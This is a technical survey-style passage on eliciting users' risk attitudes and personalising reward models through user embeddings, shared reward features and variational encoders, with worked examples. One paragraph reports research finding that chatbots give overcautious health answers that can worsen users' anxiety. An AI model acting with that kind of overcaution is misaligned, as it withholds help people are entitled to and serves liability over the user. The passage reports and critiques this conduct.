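Developers who want better evidence than a single choice can ask users about risk directly. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the main methods, beginning with self-report. A travel assistant could ask users how early they reached the airport for their last ten flights, but people forget such details, remember unusual events too well and tend to present themselves favourably. A general question about how willing they are to take risks works better. In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2005), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues had about 22,000 people in Germany rate their willingness on an 11-point scale. The ratings predicted every risky behaviour they examined, including smoking, self-employment and holding shares, while answers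 to a standard lottery question did not predict all of them.

A multiple price list sets out a series of choices that gradually become more favourable to the riskier option. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points in each row. The safer option pays 16 cents more on average in the fourth row, and the riskier one pays 18 cents more in the fifth. Someone who ignores risk therefore switches to the riskier option in the fifth row, and a cautious person switches later. In the last row both higher prizes are certain, so anyone who still takes the $2.00 has probably misunderstood. But a list takes effort to complete, and its order and range can influence where people switch.

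Random lottery pairs ask a person to choose between two gambles. Of these methods, this one is the most similar to ordinary reward-model data, and each question is easy to understand. But no single answer reveals a person's risk attitude, so a developer has to estimate it with a model such as those in the previous section, where noise can be mistaken for caution. Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers reduces the number of questions needed.

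In an ordered lottery task, the person picks one option from a ranked set. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine they had won €100,000 and could invest any part of it, in steps of €20,000, in an asset with equal chances of doubling or halving in two years. Someone who invests €40,000 ends up with either €140,000 or €80,000. One answer gives a rough measure of a person's caution, but it doesn't show whether they would answer the same way next week.

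The remaining method is to observe behaviour. An investment assistant with access to a trading account can see real decisions of the kind it will later make for the user. But it may not know which alternatives the user considered. If someone buys one fund without looking at the other two hundred, the purchase isn't evidence of how they would rank those funds. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest then asking the user how satisfied they were with the decision.

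They also consider starting from averages for people of the same sex or age. For a user who differs from their group, this repeats the pooled model's error on a smaller scale.

### Agreement between the methods

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hypothetical choice experiments to tailor an assistant. One reason is that people choose differently when the money is real. Holt and Laury's subjects were more cautious when they would receive the payoffs, and raising the payoffs made them more cautious still, but only when the payoffs were real. An assistant's set-up questions would normally be hypothetical, so the answers would tend to make users look less cautious than they are.

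Another reason is that the order of subjects, from least to most risk-averse, changes with the method used to measure risk aversion, as Holt and Laury found in a later review. A user-conditioned model depends on that order because its purpose is to tell people apart. If one method simply made everyone look more cautious than another, a developer could correct for the difference.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compares choices with valuations, in which people state the sum that would make two options equally good. If everyone in a group slightly prefers a safe payment to a gamble, but their choices are noisier than their valuations, 60% might choose the safe payment while 90% give valuations that favour it. Their preferences would then seem to change with the method, even though they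 stayed the same.

When O'Donoghue and colleagues allowed for this, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of a further 424 clearly conflicted with stable preferences. But they could test the 424 more strongly, because the same people had given both choices and valuations. Assuming that tastes and noise were both normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the 84 groups of data in that test. Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the rest, so no single correction would convert one kind of answer into the other.

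*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest recent evidence on the stability of risk preference. It combines 358 measures of risk preference from surveys that followed a total of 579,114 people over time. Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
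|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices in gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These results are discouraging for reward models, which learn from choices. The usual remedy is to average over repeated measurements, as Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, recommend. If errors are independent, the average of k measurements that each have reliability ρ has a reliability of

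$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

If one measurement has a reliability of 0.25, it takes twelve to reach 0.8, a common standard for a dependable test. Each measurement is a whole task, usually made up of many choices.

Averaging would not bring choices and self-reports into agreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.1 or less between different kinds of measure. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction for unreliability, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For choice tasks and stated willingness, this gives 0.1/√(0.25 × 0.61), or about 0.26. This figure is rough because the averages come from different sets of measures, but it suggests the two methods mostly measure different things. A developer therefore has to decide which one the assistant should follow.

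Clatterbuck and colleagues propose starting with the general question, in which users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The developer then assigns each user to one of five classes. For an international flight, the assistant would plan for users in the most cautious class to arrive six hours early, those in the middle class three hours early, and those in the boldest class one hour early. It then adjusts to the user's behaviour in each area of life separately. The researchers expect this to work better than learning from behaviour alone, but have not tested it.

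### A climber who is careful with money

A general score can still mislead if a person's risk aversion differs between domains. A climber might lead dangerous routes but keep her savings in a deposit account. In the random parameter model, her risk aversion ω could be −2 for climbs and 2 for investments. With a precision of 1 and pairs of options between which someone with ω = 0 would be indifferent, she takes the riskier climb 88% of the time and the riskier investment 12% of the time. A model with one ω, trained on equal numbers of both choices, estimates it at zero and predicts 50% for each, so her consistent preferences look like random choice. If nine-tenths of her recorded choices are about money, the estimate rises to about 1.4, and the predicted chance that she takes the riskier climb falls to 20%.

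Studies have found people like her. The bungee jumpers in *Domain Specificity in Experimental Measures and Participant Recruitment* took high recreational risks but only moderate financial ones. Smokers in the same research took more health risks than non-smokers, but not more risks in other areas, according to the summary in *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries*.

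It is less clear how common such people are. Blais and Weber asked 359 adults how likely they were to take various ethical, financial, health, social and recreational risks. Answers varied about seven times as much across the five domains within each person as they did between people. This figure overstates how much people's patterns differ, because it includes differences between domains that nearly everyone shares. For example, if most people would rather argue with their boss than have an affair with someone married, that preference adds to the variation within each person but doesn't distinguish one person from another.

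People's stated willingness to take risks in one area only partly predicts their willingness in another, although Dohmen and colleagues' survey found a large common component in their answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that this component explained about 60% of the variation in answers about risk in general and in driving, money, sport, career and health. That figure is consistent with the correlations between the answers, which were about 0.5. If six questions all have correlations of 0.5 with one another, the main component accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 58%, of the variation. But a correlation of 0.5 also means that people's answers about money account for only 0.5², or 25%, of the variation in their answers about sport.

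Suppose attitudes follow a normal distribution with this correlation. Among people who are one standard deviation more cautious than average with money, about 4% are at least one standard deviation bolder than average in sport. A model given only the climber's finances will therefore predict that she is somewhat cautious on rock too. That prediction is reasonable for people with her finances but wrong for her, and only evidence about her climbing can correct it.

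A model could represent her attitude to risk in each domain as a general level plus an adjustment for that domain. Both parts seem useful. Dohmen and colleagues found that the question about a specific context was usually the best predictor of behaviour in that context. In Reeck and colleagues' experiment, a general factor based on all the domains of a questionnaire predicted paid gambles better than the investing questions did, possibly because it combines forty answers, so errors in any one matter less.

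Learning the adjustments requires labelled choices from every domain. At twelve tasks per domain, five domains would require sixty tasks, although sharing information between domains would reduce the number. The developer also has to define the domains correctly. *DOSPERT+M*, a survey in the United States, found that attitudes to medical risk correlated poorly with attitudes to other health and safety risks. Knowing that a patient rides a motorcycle without a helmet may therefore be of little help in predicting whether they would choose the operation.

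Yet the climber may not have two different attitudes to risk at all. In the model that Blais and Weber use, a person weighs the benefit they see in an activity against the danger they see. A simple version scores it as

$$\text{score} = b - k\,r,$$

where b is the perceived benefit, r is the perceived risk and k is the person's aversion to perceived risk. Let k be 2 and let doing nothing score zero. If the climber gives a route a benefit of 8 and a risk of 3, it scores 2 and she climbs it. If she gives shares a benefit of 3 and a risk of 4, they score −5 and she avoids them. The same k explains both decisions.

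Blais and Weber cite earlier work in which k was fairly stable across situations once researchers had measured how people saw the risks. The study of bungee jumpers found that perceived benefit explained most of the differences in risk-taking, and perceived risk explained rather less. An assistant that had recorded only the climber's high tolerance for recreational risk might offer her a bungee jump. If she rates its benefit at only 2 and its risk at 3, the jump scores −4 and she will refuse. One number for her attitude to risk might be enough if the model also had her ratings of each option's benefit and risk, but her recorded choices don't include them.

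### The assistant as proxy or as tool

Even a developer who could measure the climber's attitudes perfectly would still have to decide how an assistant should use them. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two options. A proxy represents the user and takes the risks the user would take. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or closely limits its attitude to risk, and the user may choose from a menu of such tools.

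Whether an assistant should act as the user's proxy depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and wins. If caution is only a means of getting money, the client has lost nothing. But if the client also cares about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit. The second view favours a proxy, as does concern about paternalism, since an assistant that overrides a considered choice replaces the user's judgement with the developer's. Users can also accept responsibility more easily for what a proxy does, because they can recognise its actions as the kind they would take.

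Clatterbuck and colleagues see considerable strengths in the tool model for several reasons. People's attitudes to risk can work against their own aims. They cite an investment firm's hypothetical example in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. Someone who always chooses the safest investment may retire with much less than they wanted. Human professionals also set limits. A doctor need not perform every risky operation a patient asks for, and a financial adviser need not help a client put everything into cryptocurrency. Developers may be liable for their assistants' reckless actions. Users' attitudes are also hard to measure, which is a further argument for a few broad classes.

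Some of their arguments are weaker for choices that affect only the person making them. For instance, they say a self-driving car should not copy a reckless driver, but such a driver endangers other people. The investment example does concern the user's own interests, but it doesn't settle whether a cautious saver has made a mistake. The climber may know exactly how much return she gives up by keeping her money in a deposit account, and think that never losing 44% is worth it.

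Limits set by developers can also do harm. In *Position*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that overcautious answers to health questions can worsen anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that this caution partly serves to protect companies from liability. In a small test, they put 21 questions to three chatbots, and one author labelled the answers. However, they don't favour personalisation as the remedy, because people would have to give AI companies sensitive details about their mental health.

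A compromise is to follow the user's attitude to risk within limits. But even a tool has to know something about the user to match them with the right option and to tell whether a limit is stopping a mistake or a considered choice. Lara Buchak argues that an adviser who doesn't know someone's attitude should adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable. An assistant that follows this rule will recommend the drug treatment to every patient it knows too little about, and so will a proxy that uses the population-average ranking in place of the missing information.

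## User embeddings and shared reward features

A reward model can store what it has learned about a person as a list of numbers, called a user embedding. The numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model until they help predict that person's choices. Nobody has to decide in advance whether they measure caution, a liking for short answers or something without a name.

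### An embedding placed before the prompt

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, feed the embedding into a language model as if it were text. They call the method P-RLHF. A language model turns each piece of a word into a vector before processing it, and P-RLHF puts a few extra vectors in front of those for the prompt. The extra vectors can be a generic embedding plus a personal offset, or a weighted mix of K vectors that all users share:

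$$e_u = e_0 + o_u \qquad\text{or}\qquad e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,v_k.$$

In the mix, only the K weights belong to one user, so people with similar tastes help to train the same vectors.

The training loss has a user-specific part and a user-agnostic part. For a reward model it is

$$L = -\sum \Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen},u) - r(\text{rejected},u)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen},u_0) - r(\text{rejected},u_0)\big)\Big].$$

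The second term uses the same choices but replaces every user with one blank user, u₀, whose embedding is the generic e₀. This is the pooled model's loss, so among the hundred patients, anyone without their own embedding gets the same 85% and 15% as before. Li and colleagues usually weighted the two terms equally. When they dropped the second term, accuracy for known users rose from 91% to 94%, but the generic embedding's accuracy fluctuated widely during training.

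These figures come from a test with ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Li and colleagues relabeled the choices so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They trained the language model directly on the 23,299 choices, without a separate reward model. The model learned both preferences, and wrote empty summaries for the three people who preferred shorter ones. With the generic embedding, it correctly predicted 55% of choices by people outside the ten, the same as with pooled training.

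In principle, this design can represent a patient who prefers the operation, because the network takes the embedding and the option together as input and can give any option any score for any user. The difficulty is the data, since the ten people supplied an average of about 2,300 choices each, all governed by one simple rule. P-RLHF has no step for fitting an embedding to a new user's first few choices, so a new user who provides no self-description gets the generic embedding.

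### Weights on shared features

Li and colleagues also describe a reward model that multiplies the user embedding by the network's internal description of an answer, instead of placing it before the prompt. Three other groups built their methods around this form. A shared network describes each option by a few numbers, called reward features, and a user's score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_u(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{uj}\,\phi_j(A).$$

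Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights, which matters for unusual users.

Training first learns the shared features and the weights of each user in the data. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights. This is logistic regression, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. Learning the features and weights together is harder, partly because doubling a feature and halving its weights leaves the rewards unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found this joint training unstable, so they penalize large weights and start from a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table of users and their choices by a few strong patterns.

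Suppose the network has learned two features, benefit and spread. A safer treatment has a benefit of 1 and no spread, and a riskier one has a benefit of 1.5 and a spread of 1. A useless treatment has neither. A cautious user has weights (1, −1), and a bold user has weights (1, 0.5).

| Treatment | Benefit | Spread | Cautious user's score | Bold user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
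| Riskier | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the cautious user a 62% chance of choosing the safer treatment over the riskier one, and the bold user a 73% chance of choosing the riskier one. Both users prefer the safer treatment to the useless one.

Now suppose training has merged the two features into a single quality score, benefit minus spread. The safer treatment scores 1, the riskier 0.5 and the useless 0. Any positive weight keeps them in that order. Only a negative weight ranks the riskier treatment above the safer one, but a weight of −1 gives scores of −1 for the safer treatment, −0.5 for the riskier and 0 for the useless, so the model predicts that the bold user would most like the useless treatment.

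More choices from the bold user can't solve the problem. This user prefers the riskier treatment to the safer one, a difference in quality of −0.5, and the safer one to the useless one, a difference of +1. Twice the first difference plus the second is zero, so no weight can make both preferred options score higher. The same test works with any number of features, using the chosen option's features minus the rejected option's for each of a person's choices. If some of these differences, multiplied by positive numbers, add up to zero, no set of weights can reproduce all the choices; otherwise, at least one set can.

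The model can represent a person's taste for risk only if some weighted combination of the shared features varies with risk separately from quality. No single feature has to measure the spread of outcomes. For example, two features could measure "benefit minus spread" and "benefit plus half the spread", because subtracting one from the other leaves a multiple of the spread.

### Mixtures and ideal points

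In LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the cautious user's weights of (1, −1) on benefit and spread would not be allowed. Training has to find features that are each a complete scoring function, such as "benefit minus spread" and "benefit plus half the spread". If a user puts weight w on the first and the rest on the second, the riskier treatment scores 1 − 1.5w more than the safer one, so the user prefers it if w is below two-thirds.

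This restriction prevents some absurd rankings, because if every shared function ranks the useless treatment last, every user's mixture does too. It also means that no user can prefer the riskier treatment if every shared function prefers the safer one. With only one shared function, every user's weight is 1 and LoRe is a pooled model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different idea, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point, and they prefer options closer to it. PAL places the ideal point within a mixture of K prototypes, again with weights that are never negative and add up to one. In simplified form, the score is

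$$r_u(A) = -\lVert \phi(A) - a_u \rVert^2, \qquad a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,p_k.$$

A person at a prototype with a benefit of 2 and a spread of 0 prefers the safer treatment, which scores −1 against −1.25 for the riskier one. A person at a prototype with the same benefit but a spread of 1 prefers the riskier treatment, which scores −0.25 against −2 for the safer one. This second person would still refuse a treatment with the riskier one's benefit of 1.5 but a spread of 3, which scores −4.25. An ideal point can therefore represent a patient who accepts only a limited amount of risk. The bold user's weights of (1, 0.5) reward every increase in spread, so they can't represent such a patient unless the network supplies another feature.

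Expanding the square gives a score of −‖φ(A)‖² + 2a_u·φ(A), apart from a constant that cancels when the user compares options. The first term is the same for every user and the second is a weighted sum of features, so the two approaches are close. Chen and colleagues also have a version that replaces the distance with a product, and Bose and colleagues point out that that version is a special case of their own formula.

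PAL can't place anyone outside the range of its prototypes. In the example, PAL assigns an ideal spread of at most 1 to a patient whose actual ideal is 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future versions could keep learning new prototypes as users arrive.

### Whether training finds a direction for risk

If everyone in the training data has the cautious user's weights, a quality score that merges benefit and spread fits their choices perfectly. Training then doesn't push the network to separate the two, even if it is large enough to do so. The resulting model can represent everyone in the training data and still fail to represent a new user who prefers the riskier option.

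Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) turn this into a formal condition in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. For each direction among the features, they square how far each user's weights extend along it and add up the squares. They assume that even the smallest of these totals is at least proportional to the number of users divided by the number of features. Under this and some technical assumptions, they prove that training recovers the true features, up to a rotation, and that a new user can rely on them.

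In a population of 85 cautious and 15 bold users, the smallest total is about 16.7. With 98 cautious and 2 bold users it is 2.2, and with no bold users it is zero. The guarantee weakens as bold users become rarer and disappears when there are none, although the condition doesn't imply that learning must fail when the total is small.

A taste for risk also competes with other differences between people. Suppose users split evenly over whether they like long answers, and length matters in half of all pairs. Suppose also that 15% of users prefer riskier options, and risk matters in 2% of pairs. If a share p of users differs from the rest on a share s of the pairs, that difference explains an amount of variation proportional to p(1 − p)s. Length then explains about 50 times as much variation as risk, or about 320 times as much if only 2% of users prefer riskier options.

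A developer who keeps only a few features may therefore lose the one for risk. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of features on PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people, after adding simulated users' choices. With 40 choices from each new user, using more than six features brought little improvement. Six may be a sensible number for average accuracy, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model captures a preference that few people have and that shows up in few pairs.

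In practice, a reward model may need more shared features than the minimum that could represent its users' preferences. P-RLHF with two shared vectors could have assigned one to each type of Reddit annotator, but it predicted only about half of the minority's choices, compared with 95% with five vectors. The extra vectors may make the difference between the two types easier to learn.

The training data must also record which choices came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues took the features of a pooled model, trained without that information, and fitted personal weights to them for 500 new simulated users. The resulting models did no better than the pooled model. When they learned the features with raters' identities, the model predicted about 70% of the new users' choices after being fitted to ten from each. A developer with an existing pooled model therefore can't count on personalising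 it by refitting its last layer.

Even with user identities, the features can only reflect differences that the data contain. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users with opposing tastes in matters such as length, and asked GPT-4 to label the features that PReF had learned. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the simulated traits. Learning a feature for risk requires pairs of options that differ in risk and people who disagree about them. A developer might instead calculate the spread from each option's odds and add it as a feature by hand. Barreto and colleagues say their model should easily accept added features, although they have in mind measures that people agree on, such as safety and factuality. A new user who likes risk could then have a positive weight on spread even if nobody in the training data did.

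### More raters or more choices from each

Barreto and colleagues also show how much a developer gains from recruiting more people instead of asking the same people more questions. Suppose m raters each make n choices. For a fixed model, their bound limits the gap between the average loss on these choices and the average loss over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no more than

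$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The losses lie between 0 and 1. V_within is the variance of the loss across one rater's choices, averaged over raters, and V_between is the variance of the average loss across raters. Only V_within is divided by n, so asking the same people more questions makes the estimate for each of them more precise but provides no information about people outside the sample.

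For example, suppose both variances and δ are 0.05. With 100 raters making ten choices each, the bound is 0.077. Unlimited choices from those raters would reduce it only to 0.074, but the same total of 1,000 choices, made by 1,000 different raters, would reduce it to 0.028. For a given total number of choices, the bound is always lowest with one choice per rater.

Developers who want to learn shared features can't follow that advice literally, because one choice from each person gives no evidence about which choices go together. Similarly, one choice from each of the hundred patients couldn't distinguish firm preferences from noise. Barreto and colleagues let the model draw extra choices from each user to fit the weights, so that their theory applies to the whole procedure. In practice, a developer needs many raters and at least several choices from each.

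When training selects a model from a large family, g also grows with the logarithm of a suitable measure of the family's size. A model that distinguishes users belongs to a larger family than a pooled one, so it may need more data. If all users agree, the extra data brings no benefit.

The bound also applies to the average user. Suppose 2% of people have a particular taste for risk. A sample of 100 raters has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a model that is wrong about everyone with that taste may still have a low average loss. A sample of 1,000 raters would include 20 of them on average, which gives the model some examples to learn from.

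### How many choices a new user has to make

Once the features exist, the developer needs only a few choices from each newcomer. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of PAL, that the number needed grows roughly with the number of prototypes and not with the much larger number of dimensions in the model's description of an answer. The tests that Bose and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran on new users gave these results:

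| Model and users | Choices from each new user | Accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, simulated users | 9 | 93% | 86% |
| LoRe, Reddit annotators | 50 | 67% | 64% |
| LoRe, PRISM participants | about 4 | 71% | 61% |
| PAL, simulated preferences for length | 10 | 92% | 55% |

The simulated users make the task easier than it would be with real people. Bose and colleagues created their users by mixing ten existing reward models, with nonnegative weights that summed to one, which is the form LoRe assumes. The figure in the table is for their most varied population. PAL was tested on the relabelled Reddit data, in which people differ only in whether they prefer long or short summaries. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat P-RLHF by 36 percentage points for new users, but PAL had ten choices from each new user and P-RLHF had none.

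The rows for real people show gains of three and ten percentage points. The larger gain is striking because it took only about four choices per person. LoRe and the pooled model use the same frozen description of each answer, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But these accuracies cover all pairs, not just disagreement pairs, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for people with unusual preferences. Chen and colleagues warn that annotators in many existing datasets follow strict rubrics, which makes their preferences look more alike than they are. On one such dataset of generated images, PAL beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, which allows no personalisation.

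Choosing questions carefully reduces how many a user has to answer. PReF tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of the user's weights in each direction, then selects a pair for which its prediction could be furthest from the truth. If a patient has compared only treatments that differ in benefit, the next pair will differ in spread, provided the model has a feature for it. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, 15 questions selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

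They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned entirely from simulated users. Each volunteer chose between two answers 15 times so that PReF could fit their weights. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Features learned from simulated people can therefore be useful for real ones, at least for style.

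### The ranking that remains without personal information

In P-RLHF, a new user with no description gets the generic embedding. If training fully minimises the user-agnostic loss, this embedding produces the population-average ranking. Known users can end up with the same ranking if the developer heavily penalises their personal offsets. As an offset shrinks to zero, the user's embedding becomes the generic one, and the two terms of the loss become identical.

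With shared features, the effect of a penalty depends on where it pulls the user's weights. PReF's penalty pulls them towards zero, where every option has the same score and the model gives each a 50% chance of winning any comparison. With no ranking to use, an assistant would have to fall back on its default behaviour. A developer can get a more useful starting point by pulling the weights towards the average user's instead. Chen and colleagues suggest starting PAL's new users from a similar average.

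For 85 cautious and 15 bold users, the average weights are (1, −0.775), which put the safer treatment 0.275 ahead. Suppose a new patient chooses the riskier treatment n times, and the developer penalizes the patient's estimated weights by β/2 times their squared distance from the average. The estimated ranking changes only when n exceeds 0.44β, which takes five choices at β = 10 and 45 at β = 100. In both cases, the model would keep the majority's ranking for a patient who faces the decision once. A weaker penalty would let the ranking change after fewer choices, even if the patient made them by mistake.

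Average weights usually give the population-average ranking, but not always, because they also reflect the strength of each person's preferences. If the 15 bold users had a weight of 6 on spread, the average weight on spread would be 0.05, and the riskier treatment would rank first. A pooled model trained on the same people's choices would still rank the safer one first, predicting that it would be chosen 53% of the time.

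If a reward model has too few features, it can give a user the majority's ranking even when it has plenty of data about that user. For example, if the features don't separate risk from quality, the model may still learn that a patient likes short, informal answers. But as long as it gives quality a positive weight, it will rank the safer treatment first for this patient, as it does for everyone else. More choices from the patient would change only the weights, so the developer would have to change the features to fix this.

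## Inferring a user variable from a few choices

With a stored embedding or a set of weights, the developer has to run a small optimisation for every new user. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a second neural network, called the encoder. It takes a handful of the person's earlier choices and estimates their user variable z in a single pass.

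### From labelled pairs to a score

The encoder takes a set of labelled pairs, called the context. Each pair contains two options the person compared and a record of which one they chose. In the version for chatbot answers, a language model first turns each answer and its prompt into a vector. A small network then summarises each pair, and an attention layer combines the summaries, weighting some pairs more than others. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every component of z. The mean is the best guess about the person, and the standard deviation measures how uncertain that guess is.

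During training, the model draws z at random from this distribution:

$$z = \mu + s\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1).$$

Another network, the decoder, takes z and a new option and returns a score, r(option, z). The Bradley–Terry formula works as before, except that the scores now depend on the user:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big).$$

The decoder can combine z and the option in any way, so it can rank the operation first for one patient and the drug treatment first for another. If z only added a constant to all of a user's scores, the constant would cancel and everyone would get the same ranking. A simplified version in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) is similarly limited because its adjustment depends on z and on whether an option is labelled A or B, but not on what the option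 is. It can't favour the riskier option when that is A in one pair and B in the next.

Like the models with shared features, VPL needs training data that records which choices came from the same person.

### Fit to the choices and distance from the prior

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of people's choices, averaged over every possible value of z. Computing that average takes too much computation, so VPL maximises a two-term lower bound on it, which needs only values of z sampled from the encoder.

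One term measures fit. The model draws z from a user's context and predicts another of that user's choices. The term increases with the probability the model gave to the option the user chose.

The other term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for a user's z is from the prior. The prior is a fixed distribution that describes z before the model has any information about the user, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical, so encoding any information about a user increases it. This discourages the encoder from memorising each user separately.

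Write C for the context and q(z | C) for the encoder's distribution. In the form given by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training maximises the average over users of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where p(z) is the prior and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a standard normal prior, each component of z contributes ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) to the divergence.

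### One patient's earlier choices

Suppose z has one component, a patient's willingness to take medical risks, and the trained decoder scores the operation 5(z − 1.1) higher than the drug treatment. Patients with z above 1.1 then prefer the operation. If z follows the prior across the population, the average predicted chance of choosing the operation is 15%, the same as among the hundred patients.

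One of the fifteen who want the operation has made three earlier decisions. This patient took a strong medicine with serious side effects over a mild one, knee surgery over physiotherapy, and an experimental therapy over standard care. To keep the example simple, assume that each of these pairs divides patients exactly as the operation does, so that the same formula applies. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution that an ideal encoder would approximate:

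$$p(z \mid C) \propto p(z) \prod_i P(\text{choice}_i \mid z).$$

| Earlier riskier choices in the context | Mean of z | Standard deviation of z | Predicted chance of choosing the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 15% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.48 | 83% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.46 | 88% |

The first choice has the largest effect because this decoder assumes firm preferences, so a cautious patient would rarely choose the stronger medicine. But a cautious patient who ticked the wrong box would also get a prediction of 71%.

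The variable only has to contain whatever affects later choices, which here is a single number, so it doesn't need to store the patient's medical history.

The example also shows that a large β can penalize using the patient's earlier choices. The pooled model's loss on this patient's choice of the operation is 1.90. With three earlier choices in the context, VPL's average loss falls to about 0.20, but the divergence is about 1.91. At β = 1 the total is 2.11, so ignoring the context would give a slightly lower total for this one prediction. At β = 0.1 the total is 0.39.

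Adding a fourth earlier choice, between the city hospital's operation and the county hospital's less successful one, would not change the last row of the table. Everyone picks the city hospital, so the probability of that choice is the same at every value of z and cancels in Bayes' rule. A context of only such pairs, however many, would leave the distribution over the patient's z equal to the prior.

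Poddar and colleagues saw this effect in a task where a simulated robot had to learn how a user sorts kitchen objects. Questions about objects that all users put in the same place left z uncertain, and accuracy rose with the number of questions because a longer list was more likely to include a useful one. But if 2% of pairs involve a real difference in risk, eight choices between randomly selected pairs have only a 15% chance of including one of them. Raising that chance to 90% would take 114 choices.

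A later method makes the weight of each pair explicit. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives every labelled pair its own normal distribution and multiplies these together. The mean of the product is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2},$$

so a pair that says little about the user can have a large sᵢ and hardly affect the result.

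For a patient with no recorded choices, the developer has only the prior. Averaging the predictions over the prior gives the operation a 15% chance of being chosen, the same as the pooled model. Setting z to the prior's mean of 0 gives 0.4%, because that value describes a typical patient, who firmly prefers the drug treatment. Both methods rank the drug treatment first.

### Scores on different scales

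We can learn only the differences between scores from a user's choices. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that a model could therefore add the same amount to all of one user's scores for a prompt without changing any prediction.

The size of the gaps is also poorly determined for people who choose consistently. If a patient always picks the operation, a gap of 5 gives that choice a probability of 99.3% and a gap of 50 gives it practically 100%, so the loss differs by less than 0.01 between them. In practice, Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced scores of vastly different sizes.

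This doesn't affect the ranking for any one patient, but it can let the users with the largest scores dominate the training when a developer trains one assistant for everybody. It also makes it hard to find the options users disagree on, because scores aren't comparable between users.

Poddar and colleagues' solution is to replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the option to others from a comparison set:

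$$\tilde r(A,z) = \operatorname{average}_B\; \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big).$$

Two hypothetical patients both rank the operation first, the drug treatment second and no treatment last. The model's scores for these options are 20, 10 and 0 for the first patient and 2, 1 and 0 for the second. Each option's new score is the predicted probability that the patient would choose it over another option, averaged across the other two. The new scores are 1.00, 0.50 and 0.00 for the first patient and 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19 for the second. This is Borda count again, but calculated from one person's predicted choices instead of the whole population's, so it keeps that person's ranking.

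This worked better than the alternatives when a simulated robot had to find the user's preferred place in a maze. Dividing each user's scores by their average ruined the robot's performance, while dividing by the largest score worked fairly well.

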